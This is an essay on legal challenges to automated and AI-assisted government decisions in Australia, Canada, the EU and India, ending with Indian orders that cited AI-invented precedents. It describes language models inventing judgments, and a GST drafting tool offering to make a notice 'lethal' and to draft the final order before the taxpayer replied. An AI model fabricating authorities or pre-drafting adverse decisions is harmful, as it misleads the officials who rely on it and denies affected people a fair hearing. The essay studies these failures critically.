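In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$821,000 was tax and A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The officer handling the request, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men and agreed to a lump-sum payment of the tax while the office considered the interest. He then entered some details into one of the office's hundreds of template letters. The system generated the letter and sent it from another location under a Deputy Commissioner's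 name. Celantano did not read it.

The office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that it said included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then insisted that he still owed nearly all the interest. According to Accountants Daily, it later explained that the system had not let the officer customise the wording or the interest calculation.

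Pintarich argued in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) that the letter was a decision to cancel the interest, so the office had no power to decide the matter again. All three appeal judges read the letter as he did, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington dismissed his appeal. They held that a decision of this kind needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so large a sum.

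The majority took this two-part description from an earlier refugee case. In that case the tribunal member had plainly made up his mind, and the only dispute was about when his decision became final. The majority accepted that the result might look unfair to Pintarich and that people might doubt whether they could rely on official letters, but they thought the circumstances were unusual and unlikely to recur often.

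Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a human mind stands behind every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and pointed to a statute under which a computer program's decisions already counted as the agency's own. His test was whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practice and whether the outside world would understand the officer's action as a decision. The letter met that test. Kerr reasoned that the tax office could not have disowned a letter that Celantano had dictated, received back with a mistake and signed without checking, and he saw no difference here. He also worried about the bank, which had lent money relying on the letter.

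The dissent is more convincing, at least if one takes the older cases seriously. In *Gordhandas Bhanji*, Justice Bose refused to let a police commissioner explain away the plain words of his own letter, but the Australian majority relied on that kind of later explanation. In India, people complain of non-application of mind to get rid of a bad order, whereas in *Pintarich* the agency benefited from its own officer's failure to think and the taxpayer was left worse off. A court could have avoided this by treating the unread letter as a real but defective decision, which stands until someone shows that it was unlawful. Kerr noted that the tax office had chosen not to argue that the letter was a decision invalid for error. The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

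If applied strictly, the majority's definition also causes problems for agencies, because a refusal that a program produces without human involvement would not be a decision either, unless a statute makes it one.

### The visa officer's screen

Celantano admitted in court that he had not read the letter. Courts seldom get such evidence, and Canadian judges had to decide how to proceed without it.

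Canada's immigration department gave its officers a tool called Chinook to cope with large numbers of applications. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department describes it as a Microsoft Excel-based tool that displays information from its case system in a more convenient form. The department denies that Chinook uses AI or recommends decisions.

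In *Haghshenas* (2023), according to a summary by the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA), an officer in Ankara refused a work permit because the applicant had not shown that he would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The applicant argued that Chinook had made the decision, but Justice Brown held that the officer had made it. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the officer's input, but thought this irrelevant because under *Vavilov* a court examines the record and the decision and asks whether the decision is reasonable. To hold otherwise, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance".

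The factual basis for this was thin. Prehar points out in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that nobody had explained to the judge how Chinook works, and that the government had not answered the applicant's claims about it. This is probably why the judge accepted something about Chinook that the department denies. In its briefing note *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024), the department complains that several judges have linked Chinook to AI, but it still relies on *Haghshenas*.

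Three more rulings followed within about three months. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to leave anything out. In *Safarian*, the applicant did better by attacking the reasons instead of the software. The officer had used stock sentences that made little sense given the file. Justice Grammond accepted that officers may use stock sentences, but said the court must be satisfied that they turned their minds to the facts. In *Khosravi*, he thought the officer had picked out a few facts, generated standard reasons by ticking boxes that matched them, and lost the gist of the application in the process. He did not know whether Chinook had caused this. He added that if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable.

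*Khosravi* corrects *Haghshenas* on the relevance of a tool's role. A tool that selects what an officer sees also limits what he can consider, much as the departmental paper did in *Peko-Wallsend*, so its role bears directly on whether the decision is reasonable. The harder problem is proving that the tool left something out. Applicants in an earlier case had complained that the department did not keep the Chinook spreadsheets, and the judge left the point open. In the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), as CILA reports, Justice Battista presumed that officers who used Chinook had considered all the evidence unless someone showed the contrary. He also found the tool's role irrelevant, partly because it had added nothing from outside the application. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applicants are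 entitled to know "not much at all" about such tools. An applicant therefore needs evidence of an omission, but the department holds, or has deleted, the record that might contain it.

### A score that settles the matter

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a very different approach in December 2023. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

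Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU first interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The court held that "decision" is a broad term that can include the calculation of a score. The credit agency SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. Whether the score affected OQ significantly depended on what lenders did with it, and the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

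The judges were concerned that the law would have a gap if only the bank counted as the decision-maker, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its method and the bank, which generally doesn't know the method, could not. They held that such scoring is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had serious doubts about whether German law provided that authority.

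Because the CJEU treated SCHUFA as making the decision, it did not need to ask how much a bank employee thinks before refusing a loan. Even if the employee sincerely believes that he is deciding, the test is the lender's practice, which can be observed. A Canadian judge would instead look at the file and presume that the officer had read it.

However, the CJEU set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. An officer who accepts 98 recommendations out of 100 may be signing without looking, or may be examining every file and finding that the recommendations are good. *Gordhandas Bhanji* allows an officer to act on advice alone as long as he could have refused it. To tell whether he is examining the files, a court would need to know what the officer did when the recommendation was wrong.

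### India's faceless assessments

India automated the allocation of income-tax cases and moved communication with taxpayers online, but left the decisions to people. Until 2019 a taxpayer's return usually went to an officer responsible for the area, whom the taxpayer or his accountant could visit. The government saw these meetings as an opportunity for bribery and harassment. Under a scheme it introduced in 2019, which Parliament later wrote into section 144B of the Income-tax Act 1961, an algorithm allocates each case at random to a unit that may be anywhere in the country. Separate units make the assessment, carry out enquiries, give technical advice and review drafts. They communicate with the taxpayer, and with one another, only through the National Faceless Assessment Centre. The taxpayer uploads documents to a portal and normally does not learn who is deciding his case.

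The 2019 scheme also provided for an "automated examination tool", an algorithm for checking draft orders in a standard way. Its stated aim was "to reduce the scope of discretion". That makes sense as a measure against corruption, but it is odd in a quasi-judicial process, which depends on an officer's judgment about an individual taxpayer.

Taxpayers' access to hearings suffered most. At first a taxpayer could have a hearing only if a senior officer approved the request. In *Sanjay Aggarwal* (2021) the Delhi High Court held that the department could not treat granting a hearing as optional, and in 2022 Parliament amended the section so that a taxpayer who asks for a hearing gets one by video. The same amendment retrospectively deleted a clause that had made any assessment void if officials departed from the procedure. Taxpayers could still rely on the general rules of natural justice, and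 High Courts continued to cancel assessments that broke them.

The scheme does not breach the rule in *Gullapalli*, since the unit that hears the taxpayer can also decide. But a faceless officer who does not hold a hearing knows the case only through the electronic file, and can't clear up his doubts by asking questions, as Justice Subba Rao wanted officers to do. If he overlooks a document, nobody is there to point it out, and he never has to explain a doubtful citation to the person it harms. *KMG Wires* concerned a faceless assessment, though the judges did not blame the scheme for what went wrong.

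### Two early theories

Long before most of these rulings, American legal scholars were debating whether administrative law could cope with automation. Danielle Citron, in "Technological Due Process" (2008), thought it was failing. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had coded more than 900 incorrect rules, causing hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. She argued that programmers inevitably change a statute when they translate it into code, and so make new rules without the public consultation that rulemaking requires. In her account, the affected person then gets a notice that explains nothing, and the official who hears the appeal tends to trust the computer. Later experiments on automation bias have tested this tendency.

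Citron wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the rules they applied in each case, and officials to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She also wanted agencies to publish their code and not to automate decisions that call for discretion. She criticised American courts for counting only the benefit to one person when they weigh the cost of extra procedure. A hearing that exposes a faulty program can correct thousands of other decisions, so even an expensive one may be well worth holding.

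Cary Coglianese and David Lehr were far more optimistic in "Regulating by Robot" (2017). They argued that agencies could use machine learning, in which a program derives its own predictive rule from data, within existing American law. Officials still choose the program's objective and must state it mathematically, which is more precise than many instructions from Congress. The program is then comparable to a measuring instrument. Due process depends largely on the risk of error, which an agency can estimate by testing the program on cases it has not seen. The agency could justify its decisions by disclosing the objective, the data and the test results, without explaining how the program weighed the factors in one person's case. Their argument applied only if agencies used the technology responsibly, and they noted that agencies at the time seldom left a final decision to an algorithm.

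Australia's Administrative Review Council had taken a position between these in 2004, in a report that Justice Kerr cited in *Pintarich*. The Council accepted that programs could make decisions under fixed rules, but thought that programs should generally only assist an official in discretionary matters.

Robodebt fits Citron's account closely. The program applied a formula about annual income in place of a law about fortnightly income, and nobody consulted the public about the change. But her remedies would not have been enough. The department knew which rule the program applied, and its lawyers had warned against it. Carney's tribunal hearings should have corrected thousands of cases, but the department ignored his decisions. The Italian judges came close to her view of code as rulemaking, but unlike her, they allowed automation of discretionary decisions.

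Coglianese and Lehr can't fairly be blamed for Robodebt. It used no machine learning and would have failed their own test, because a comparison with the payslips of a few hundred recipients would have exposed its errors. *Haghshenas*, where the judge cared about the result and not the tool, is the ruling that best supports their position, although an applicant for a single visa has no error rates to examine. *OQ v Land Hessen* conflicts with their position on explanation. A person affected by automated decision-making can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU extended that right to the score itself. Coglianese and Lehr hardly considered the obstacle in *Pintarich*, which is that a program's accuracy is irrelevant if a decision requires a mental process.

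### What language models changed

All these systems except SCHUFA's applied written rules, and SCHUFA's used a fixed statistical method, so each would treat the same input the same way every time. Robodebt therefore repeated one error hundreds of thousands of times. Once a lawyer had identified it, the same argument worked for everyone with an averaged debt, and a single class action could deal with them together. The department could have fixed the error by changing one step of the program.

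A language model has no such step to change. It may invent a judgment in one taxpayer's file, attach a false paragraph to a real judgment in the next, and get everything right in the third. The same request can produce a different answer on another day. After finding the first error, the department knows it has a problem, but not which other files contain errors or what kind. Models sometimes repeat the same output, and an office that keeps its requests and the answers can trace where a false passage came from. But the remedies that Citron and Holmes recommended, such as publishing the rules and letting experts examine them, require rules that can be published.

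Tests of the kind Coglianese and Lehr proposed are still useful, since an agency can use them to measure how often a model makes mistakes. But if one citation in a hundred is false, an officer with ten citations in his draft order has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one false citation. He cannot learn from the test which citations, if any, are false, so he has to look up all ten.

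## The first Indian orders challenged for invented precedents, 2024 to June 2026

Between December 2024 and September 2025, a tax tribunal, a trial judge and two tax officials in India wrote orders citing judgments that did not exist or were irrelevant to the point at issue. All four orders predate October 2025, when the Bombay High Court, in the KMG Wires case, warned officials against relying blindly on AI results. The courts that dealt with these orders disagreed about what kind of fault this was, and therefore about what should happen to the order.

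### Buckeye Trust

In March 2018 Anand Nadathur transferred assets worth Rs 669.27 crore to Buckeye Trust, a private family trust in Bengaluru. Of this, Rs 667.47 crore was his interest in several partnership firms, and the rest was unlisted shares. The trust declared no income, and the assessing officer accepted that in a one-paragraph order. Indian law taxes property that a person receives without paying for it, with an exception for a trust set up solely for the giver's relatives. In March 2024 a Principal Commissioner of Income-tax noticed that the trust deed let the trustee add anyone as a beneficiary. He set the assessment aside using his power to revise orders that are both wrong and harmful to the revenue.

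The trust appealed to the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against tax officials' orders. It argued, among other things, that the statutory definition of property mentions "shares and securities", and a partnership interest is neither. In *Buckeye Trust Vs. PCIT-2* (2024), dated 30 December, two members of the tribunal rejected this argument. They read "and" as "or", gave "share" its everyday meaning of a portion, and cited four judgments, three from the Supreme Court and one from the Madras High Court, to show that a partner's interest is a share.

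The judgments do not exist, according to the Hindustan Times. Tax Management India's *Income Tax Tribunal Recalls Order on Rs. 669 Crore Trust Investment Taxability* also reports four non-existent citations. A careful reader might have doubted the judgments without looking them up. By the members' own summaries, one held that a partner can transfer his interest, another that the interest includes a right to help manage the firm, and a third that it can be the subject of a partition suit. None of these holdings makes the interest a "share" under a tax statute. The order also contains a table of differences between shares and securities, which uses a purchase of Apple stock to illustrate the word "shares". The table reads like a chatbot's answer, though that does not prove one was used.

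Eight days later the same two members recalled the whole order on their own initiative. *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT* reproduces the text of the recall, which mentions only "certain inadvertent errors" and not AI. The order and its recall are therefore certain, but the claim that the judgments do not exist comes from press and professional reports, and the use of AI is an inference.

The trust also claimed that AI had generated the order, as TaxGuru's *Buckeye Trust Vs Registrar* records. It went to the Karnataka High Court because the member who had written the order intended to hear the appeal again. The court kept the member from doing so while the Tribunal's President considered a transfer. The President then gave the appeal to a different bench, and the court closed the case in September 2025, as *Buckeye Trust v. Registrar, ITAT* reports.

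In *Buckeye Trust Vs. PCIT-2* (2026), the new bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal dismissed the appeal again. It held that the assessing officer's failure to enquire whether the transfer was taxable alone justified the commissioner's revision. It called the officer's order "cryptic" and wrote that an order without reasoning is "lifeless". It did not mention the recalled order or decide whether a partnership interest is a share, and it left the trust free to argue the merits in the fresh assessment.

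The trust lost both times, but the invented judgments may still have made a difference. The first order rejected the trust's argument about partnership interests, which covers 99.7% of the money. Under the second, the trust can still put that argument to the assessing officer.

### Which fault decided KMG Wires

The invented judgments in KMG Wires' assessment affected only one of the two additions, for the directors' loans. The addition for purchases failed because the officer had overlooked the supplier's reply. According to the judgment as published on TaxHeal, the notice to the supplier was dated 4 March 2025 and required an answer by the next day. The supplier answered on 8 March. The delay may explain why the officer missed the reply, but the department apologised in an affidavit and did not offer this as an excuse.

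The loans addition had two other faults, the undisclosed calculation and the missing show-cause notice. The missing notice would probably have been enough to cancel it even if every citation had been genuine. The judges did not say whether the invented judgments alone would have been enough.

The judges described the whole order as a breach of natural justice. The company had argued its case that way because a High Court normally expects a taxpayer to finish an appeal first, but can step in earlier if natural justice was breached. The invented judgments may still have influenced the judges, who relied on the "peculiar facts" of the case when they let the company bypass the appeal.

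The company's lawyer argued that the department's later rectification order did not resolve the other complaints, and in any case nobody had put the order before the court. The judges cancelled the assessment, the tax demand and a notice proposing a penalty.

The judges gave the officer until 31 December 2025 to make a new assessment, in a speaking order that dealt with all the company's submissions. They also told him to give seven days' notice of any judgment he meant to cite, which lets the company test a precedent as it would test evidence. A lawyer with a week to look up three invented citations would find that they do not exist and could tell the officer before he signs. The notice helps less when a taxpayer has no lawyer, and the officer still has a duty to check the citations himself.

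### Marhabba Overseas

On 26 September 2025, an Additional Commissioner of central goods and services tax (GST) in Gujarat rejected Marhabba Overseas's defence, four days after the company filed its statement. He cited at least one judgment against each of its four main points. The company's senior advocate, S.N. Soparkar, looked up the judgments and took the results to the Gujarat High Court. TaxGuru's *Marhabba Overseas Private Limited Vs Union of India* reproduces the court's full order of 20 February 2026, which sets out Soparkar's findings.

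| What the company argued | What the official cited | What Soparkar found |
|---|---|---|
| The show-cause notice came without the documents it relied on | *Coastal Container Transporters*, Supreme Court, 2019 | A real case with the wrong page number, about classifying a service and whether a company can challenge a show-cause notice in the High Court |
| The department had skipped a form that it must issue first | *NKAS Service*, Madras High Court, 2021 | No such Madras judgment; the Jharkhand High Court decided a case of that name in the taxpayer's favour |
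| The department had reopened the investigation late and issued a second notice on the same matter | *Flock India*, Supreme Court, 2000 | A real case, about classification under excise law and refunds |
| The company had too little time to answer | *Rajasthan State Chemical Works*, Gujarat High Court, 1991 | The reference is correct, but the judgment is the Supreme Court's and concerns the meaning of a manufacturing process |

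On the fourth point the official also cited a 1993 Supreme Court judgment, *W.N. Chadha*, which Soparkar did not criticise.

All four citations refer to real disputes. An official who searched a database for the names would have found *Flock India* and *Coastal Container*, and might have corrected the court named in the other two and looked no further. Only reading the judgments would have shown that they didn't support the points they were cited for. *NKAS Service* is the worst of the four, because the official cited it to reject Marhabba's argument when the genuine judgment supports the company. It treats a failure to meet the requirements of a proper show-cause notice as a breach of natural justice, which is close to what Marhabba was arguing.

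Justices Supehia and Trivedi accepted Soparkar's account and called the official's reasoning "flawed and deceptive". It appeared to them that he had followed AI-generated citations "without reading the actual judgements". These were first impressions at a preliminary hearing, formed without evidence from the official. The justices granted interim relief until final disposal of the case and asked the department's lawyer to respond by 12 March. They also thought the case called for directions on how quasi-judicial authorities should use precedents.

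Some accounts overstate what the court did. The headline of TaxHeal's *Judicial Warning* (2026) refers to a remand, which the judges did not order, and its summary attributes to them remarks about an "independent judicial mind" that are not in the order. A summary on taxo.online is dated to the March hearing but restates the February order. No report of a final judgment or the promised directions has appeared. In August 2026 Justice Supehia, sitting with a different colleague, did cancel an order in another GST case where the officer admitted using AI. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* describes the instructions that the state tax department issued during that case.

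### A trial judge in Vijayawada

The fourth order came from a civil court, in a suit against Gummadi Usha Rani and another defendant over land in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh. The High Court had told the trial court to appoint an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects property and reports to the judge. He was to find out, with a government surveyor's help, whether the disputed land fell within a plot that one defendant had bought in 1989. The defendants asked the trial judge to strike out the commissioner's report because, they said, he had used no surveyor and had colluded with the other side. On 19 August 2025 she refused, citing four Supreme Court judgments, one of them dated 1071.

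When the defendants told the High Court that none of the four references existed, the court asked the judge to explain, which the American rule of 1941 would discourage. She reported that she had used an AI tool for the first time, had believed the references were genuine, and had since searched law journals and official databases without finding them. Hers is the only first-hand account among the four cases. A higher court can question a judge it supervises more easily than a minister or a tax officer.

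Justice Tilhari of the Andhra Pradesh High Court gave his decision on 21 January 2026. A law database lists it under the garbled title *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026), which seems to come from an English case quoted in the decision. He accepted the judge's explanation, wrote that "actual intelligence" is preferable to artificial intelligence, and told trial courts to use AI tools with "judicial application of mind". The precedents he discussed on invented citations all concerned material that lawyers or litigants had put before a court, not a judge's own order.

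He then upheld her order. He held that invented citations do not invalidate an order if the judge stated and applied the law correctly. If the judge stated the law wrongly, or misapplied it because of the AI tool, a higher court should set the order aside. He checked her order against two genuine Supreme Court judgments, which hold that a commissioner's report is only evidence and does not bind the court. The defendants could still challenge the report at the trial and cross-examine the commissioner, so they had lost nothing yet.

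This is a form of the test for material error, meaning an error that could have changed the decision. It is attractive here because the legal point was settled, and sending the case back would have produced the same order with correct citations. But under this test the reviewing court must do the research that the first decision-maker left undone. That is manageable for a rule about commissioners' reports, but much harder for a question like the one in *Buckeye Trust*, where the law was in dispute. Justice Tilhari also did not settle whether a surveyor had taken part. The trial judge had found no concrete evidence of an intentional breach of the High Court's directions, but that finding does not quite answer the complaint about the surveyor.

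The test would not have saved the tax orders either. If KMG Wires' lawyer was right that several High Courts had refused to let officers add opening balances, the principle attributed to the three invented judgments was also wrong. The official in *Marhabba* relied on a judgment that went against him. Unlike a trial judge, an official can't defend an order on grounds he did not give at the time, so a court that finds good authority for a tax officer's conclusion may be supplying a defence that the officer could not offer himself.

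The defendants appealed, and on 27 February 2026 Justices Narasimha and Aradhe of the Supreme Court of India took a much harsher view in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). They wrote that the case was of institutional concern because of the process of adjudication, not the decision on the merits. A decision based on fake judgments, they said, "is not an error in the decision making. It would be a misconduct". They ordered the trial court not to proceed on the basis of the commissioner's report for the time being. They also sent notices to the Attorney General, the Solicitor General and the Bar Council of India, and appointed the senior advocate Shyam Divan to assist them.

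At a hearing that followed the notices, the Attorney General wanted to consult the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology before giving his views, according to Newswav's *Supreme Court asks BCI to form expert panel*. Divan pointed the judges to a white paper on AI by the Court's own research centre. The Indian Express' *AI ‘hallucination’ again in a court order, SC talks of ‘institutional concern’* notes that the white paper had listed the fabrication of cases as a primary risk in November 2025. The judges asked the Bar Council to form an expert panel. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court and AI* reports that they also suggested India should build a sovereign database and its own AI model. Draft regulations for the courts followed in June 2026.

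The Bar Council is an odd body to ask about this case, because it regulates advocates and a judge had relied on the tool. It has no authority over tax officers either.

### Natural justice, application of mind, misconduct

The legal ground a court chooses affects who can complain and how much it matters that the result was correct. Under natural justice, the ground the Bombay judges used, the court asks how the affected person was treated. An invented precedent fits this ground, though not perfectly, because the complaint is weaker if the officer's legal proposition was sound and the company had argued fully against it. The usual remedy is another hearing.

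Non-application of mind describes the fault more accurately because it concerns what the decision-maker did. An official who cites a case he has not read has not considered the law, whether or not the other side had a fair hearing. The Gujarat judges described this fault without using the phrase. According to TaxTMI, it is an open question whether a taxpayer can challenge such an order on that ground. In the KMG Wires case, the phrase appears only in the summary above the judgment on TaxHeal, not in the judgment itself. Justice Tilhari used similar words, but as advice to trial courts, not as a reason for cancelling anything. The two members who decided *Buckeye Trust* in 2024 invoked non-application of mind most directly. In the order that they had to withdraw eight days later, they faulted the assessing officer for not making enquiries and cited a decision that non-application of mind to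 legal issues justifies revising an assessment.

Both labels allow the Andhra Pradesh answer that the result was right anyway. The term "misconduct" does not, because a person can commit misconduct and still reach a correct decision. The Supreme Court had good reason to rule that answer out. In January 2026 the Bombay High Court had ordered a litigant to pay Rs 50,000 for citing a fake case, and it would be strange to demand less care from a judge than from a litigant. If courts excuse invented authorities whenever the conclusion is defensible, they also give officials little reason to check their citations.

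The objection is that misconduct normally implies some personal blame. The Vijayawada judge had believed the tool, admitted the mistake and promised to be more careful, and the High Court had accepted this. The Supreme Court called such reliance misconduct on the first day of the appeal, before the other parties had answered. It did not distinguish between someone who is careless once and someone who uses the tool knowing that it invents cases. A strict label may also make people less candid. Her report is valuable because she told the High Court what she had done. A judge or tax officer who faces discipline for the same thing may prefer to write of inadvertent errors.

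A finding of misconduct leads to discipline but, unlike the other labels, does not determine whether the order stands. In February the Supreme Court said only that a "legal consequence shall follow". In July 2026, in a different case, it held that judgments based on invented precedents are void (Mittal, 2026, *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*).

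## India's Supreme Court makes invented precedent fatal, from July 2026

In February 2026, Justices Narasimha and Aradhe of the Supreme Court of India called reliance on fake judgments misconduct. In July, they decided what should happen to an order that relies on them, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), a case about a tribunal's order in a company insolvency. Two months later, another bench of the Court applied the ruling to a customs officer. Between those two rulings, two High Courts cancelled tax decisions that officers had written with AI.

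### The insolvency order

Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed a bank loan to another company in its group. The borrower defaulted, and the lender, Jammu and Kashmir Bank, asked the National Company Law Tribunal, which handles company insolvencies, to open proceedings against Essel. Essel argued that a reorganisation of the group had moved its liabilities to a different company. In August 2024 the tribunal held that the guarantee had survived the reorganisation, cited six judgments, and put Essel into insolvency.

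Pooja Ramesh Singh, one of Essel's directors, took the case to the appeal tribunal and lost in September 2025. The tribunal listed the six judgments with their references. It did "not find error" in the order, according to *Non-existent citations, real consequences* (Aggarwal, Desikan and Patel, 2026). It also pointed to clause 8 of the guarantee, which said the guarantee would continue even if Essel merged with another company.

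At the Supreme Court, Singh's senior counsel, Madhavi Divan, said that the judgments were fake and probably AI-generated. The judges looked them up and found that three do not exist, and that the other three references lead to real decisions that do not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The bank swore that its lawyers had never cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The judges took AI to be the source, which is very likely, though they recorded no explanation from the tribunal.

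The Supreme Court held that a decision relying on fake material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material affected it directly or indirectly. A court must set the decision aside if even "an iota" of fake material entered the process. The Court compared invented precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984 and killed thousands of people, because both go unnoticed until the damage is done.

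The judges did not consider whether clause 8 would have settled the case on its own. That would have been the main question under the Andhra Pradesh High Court's rule in the Vijayawada case, which upholds an order if its law is correct. The Vijayawada appeal has no reported outcome, but the July ruling leaves little scope for applying that rule.

The judges used milder language about their own profession than in February. They wrote that an advocate who cites unverified AI-generated judgments commits misconduct, but a judge who relies on them commits "a serious lapse". This partly meets the objection that misconduct implies personal blame, because a judge's honest mistake now invalidates the decision without necessarily disgracing the judge.

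The judges did not treat the tribunal's order as literally no decision, which would have left everything that happened in the insolvency after August 2024 without a legal basis. They set aside the orders of both tribunals, revived the bank's petition, told the parties to leave matters as they stood that day, and asked the tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks. In practice, an order with invented precedents binds people until a higher court cancels it. This is the only workable reading, because otherwise anyone who received an order could search its citations for a reason to ignore it. But a higher court that finds an invented precedent may no longer ask whether it affected the result.

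The judges added that their ruling had no bearing on the "rightful use of AI". They mentioned Garfield Law, an English firm that the solicitors' regulator approved in 2025 and whose AI system cannot propose case law, as a result that "can be gratifying, even inspiring". The ruling covers only fake material that someone presents or relies on as if it were a court precedent. An officer who relies on a model's false summary of a taxpayer's reply makes a mistake at least as bad, but that mistake falls under the older rules about considering the record, under which a court may still ask whether the omission was material.

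The ruling also does not cover a false precedent that appears only in the government's later defence of a decision. In November 2026 the Madhya Pradesh High Court found that the state had cited a non-existent Supreme Court judgment to defend its dismissal of a police sub-inspector, whom it had sacked within 24 hours of a sexual harassment complaint. According to the Hindustan Times' *MP High Court pulls up state government for using AI*, the judge cancelled the dismissal because the state had skipped the disciplinary inquiry, and warned the state about the fake citation.

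### A notice with the tool's suggestions left in

Five days after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Punjab and Haryana High Court cancelled a February 2025 GST notice to a company called SRO India because of how an officer had written it. The officer had uploaded the notice to the official portal with the AI tool's offers of further help still at the end. No account of the case mentions a false citation.

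ThePrint's *Punjab & Haryana HC scraps GST dept notice with AI handprints* (2026) quotes several of them. The tool offered to add that the company's "knowledge and connivance" could be inferred from the facts, to draft a "defence-proof rebuttal", and to turn the notice into an order-in-original, the officer's decision at first instance. The officer could get a stronger version just by typing "make it lethal". The offer to write the order is the most troubling, because an officer who accepted it would have had a final decision before the company had answered the notice. Nothing reported about the case shows that this officer accepted it.

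The state's lawyer said that the officer had uploaded the suggestions inadvertently. That explains how the company came to see them, but it doesn't show whether the officer had examined the company's case. The judges held that he had to examine the facts and apply his mind before issuing a notice. They cancelled the notice and everything that followed from it, and allowed the department to start again once an officer had examined the facts independently.

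The court also commented on the use of AI itself, and commentators differ on how far the comment goes. Kanoi (2026), in *AI Tool Has No Legal Sanction to Prepare GST SCN*, says the court observed that nobody had shown that the statute permits using an AI tool to prepare and issue a notice. Taxo.online's *AI Has No Statutory Authority* (2026) reports a holding that such use has no statutory sanction. Taxo.online's reading would make it unlawful for any GST officer to draft a notice with AI, however carefully he checks it, whereas Kanoi's means only that the state failed to show statutory permission in this case.

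Other judges are less willing to examine a notice, which is only an accusation. Taxscan reports that the Delhi High Court rejected as premature a taxpayer's challenge to a GST notice that allegedly cited AI-generated judgments. The court told the taxpayer to answer the notice and raise the objection with the tax authority. This saves time if the officer corrects the citations, but the taxpayer has to rely on the department to admit its own mistake. The approach would have suited SRO India less well, because the doubt there was whether any officer had considered the case.

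### An officer who admitted it

In December 2025 a state tax officer in Surat, Gujarat, cancelled the GST registration of a trader, Faiz Enterprise. A business without registration cannot lawfully charge the tax to its customers. The officer relied on three judgments, named in Taxo.online's *GST Cancellation Order Based on AI-Generated Non-Existent Case Laws Set Aside* (2026). According to the trader, one, *State of Gujarat v. Aarbee Structures*, does not exist, and the other two do not support the points the officer cited them for. In March 2026 the officer refused to restore the registration, and in May the trader lost a departmental appeal.

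On 13 August Justices Supehia and Nanavati of the Gujarat High Court said that the order seemed to rest exclusively on AI-generated case law, and warned that they might call the officer to court. A week later he appeared and apologised unconditionally in an affidavit. He explained that he was a probationer and that, through inexperience, he had used AI to draft the order and had cited non-existent and irrelevant judgments. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports that after the court's first order he attended a training programme on the use of AI in drafting.

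The state offered to revise the orders itself, or to start again with a new notice if the court cancelled them. The judges cancelled everything from the original notice to the appeal decision. They required the tax department to consider the trader's reply properly and give a reasoned order. They also warned that any breach of the department's new instructions on verifying AI output would be contempt of court.

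Because the state conceded, the judges did not have to decide whether one false citation would have been enough. They also did not ask why a probationer was cancelling registrations with so little supervision that nobody opened the judgments he cited. Arguably the department should answer for that, as Lord Greene thought in *Carltona* that a minister should.

### A customs penalty of Rs 425 crore

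In October 2025 an Additional Commissioner of Customs in Surat decided that Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya had declared natural diamonds as laboratory-grown to pay a lower tariff. He imposed a penalty of Rs 425.28 crore. The Gujarat High Court dismissed Gadiya's appeal in January 2026, and he went to the Supreme Court, where his lawyers said AI had generated several of the judgments and articles in the officer's order.

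Justice Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India*, thought it unnecessary to consider whether Gadiya had misdeclared anything. He and Justice Nagu checked the officer's authorities one by one. Some did not exist, some had fake citations, and some were real but did not lay down the ratio the officer drew from them. On 2 September the judges quoted the July ruling and cancelled both the penalty and the High Court's decision. The government's lawyer did not contest the point.

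Datta extended the rule from a tribunal to a departmental officer without discussing the extension. In July the Court had written mostly about judges, advocates and the "sanctity of adjudication", though it referred once to "a Court or an adjudicating authority". Insolvency law uses "adjudicating authority" for the company law tribunal, and customs law uses it for officers who impose penalties. The extension seems right in any case. Supreme Court Observer argues that a fabricated precedent causes the same injury whatever the official's designation. A person facing a penalty arguably needs more protection from a customs officer than from a tribunal, because the officer works for one of the parties to the dispute.

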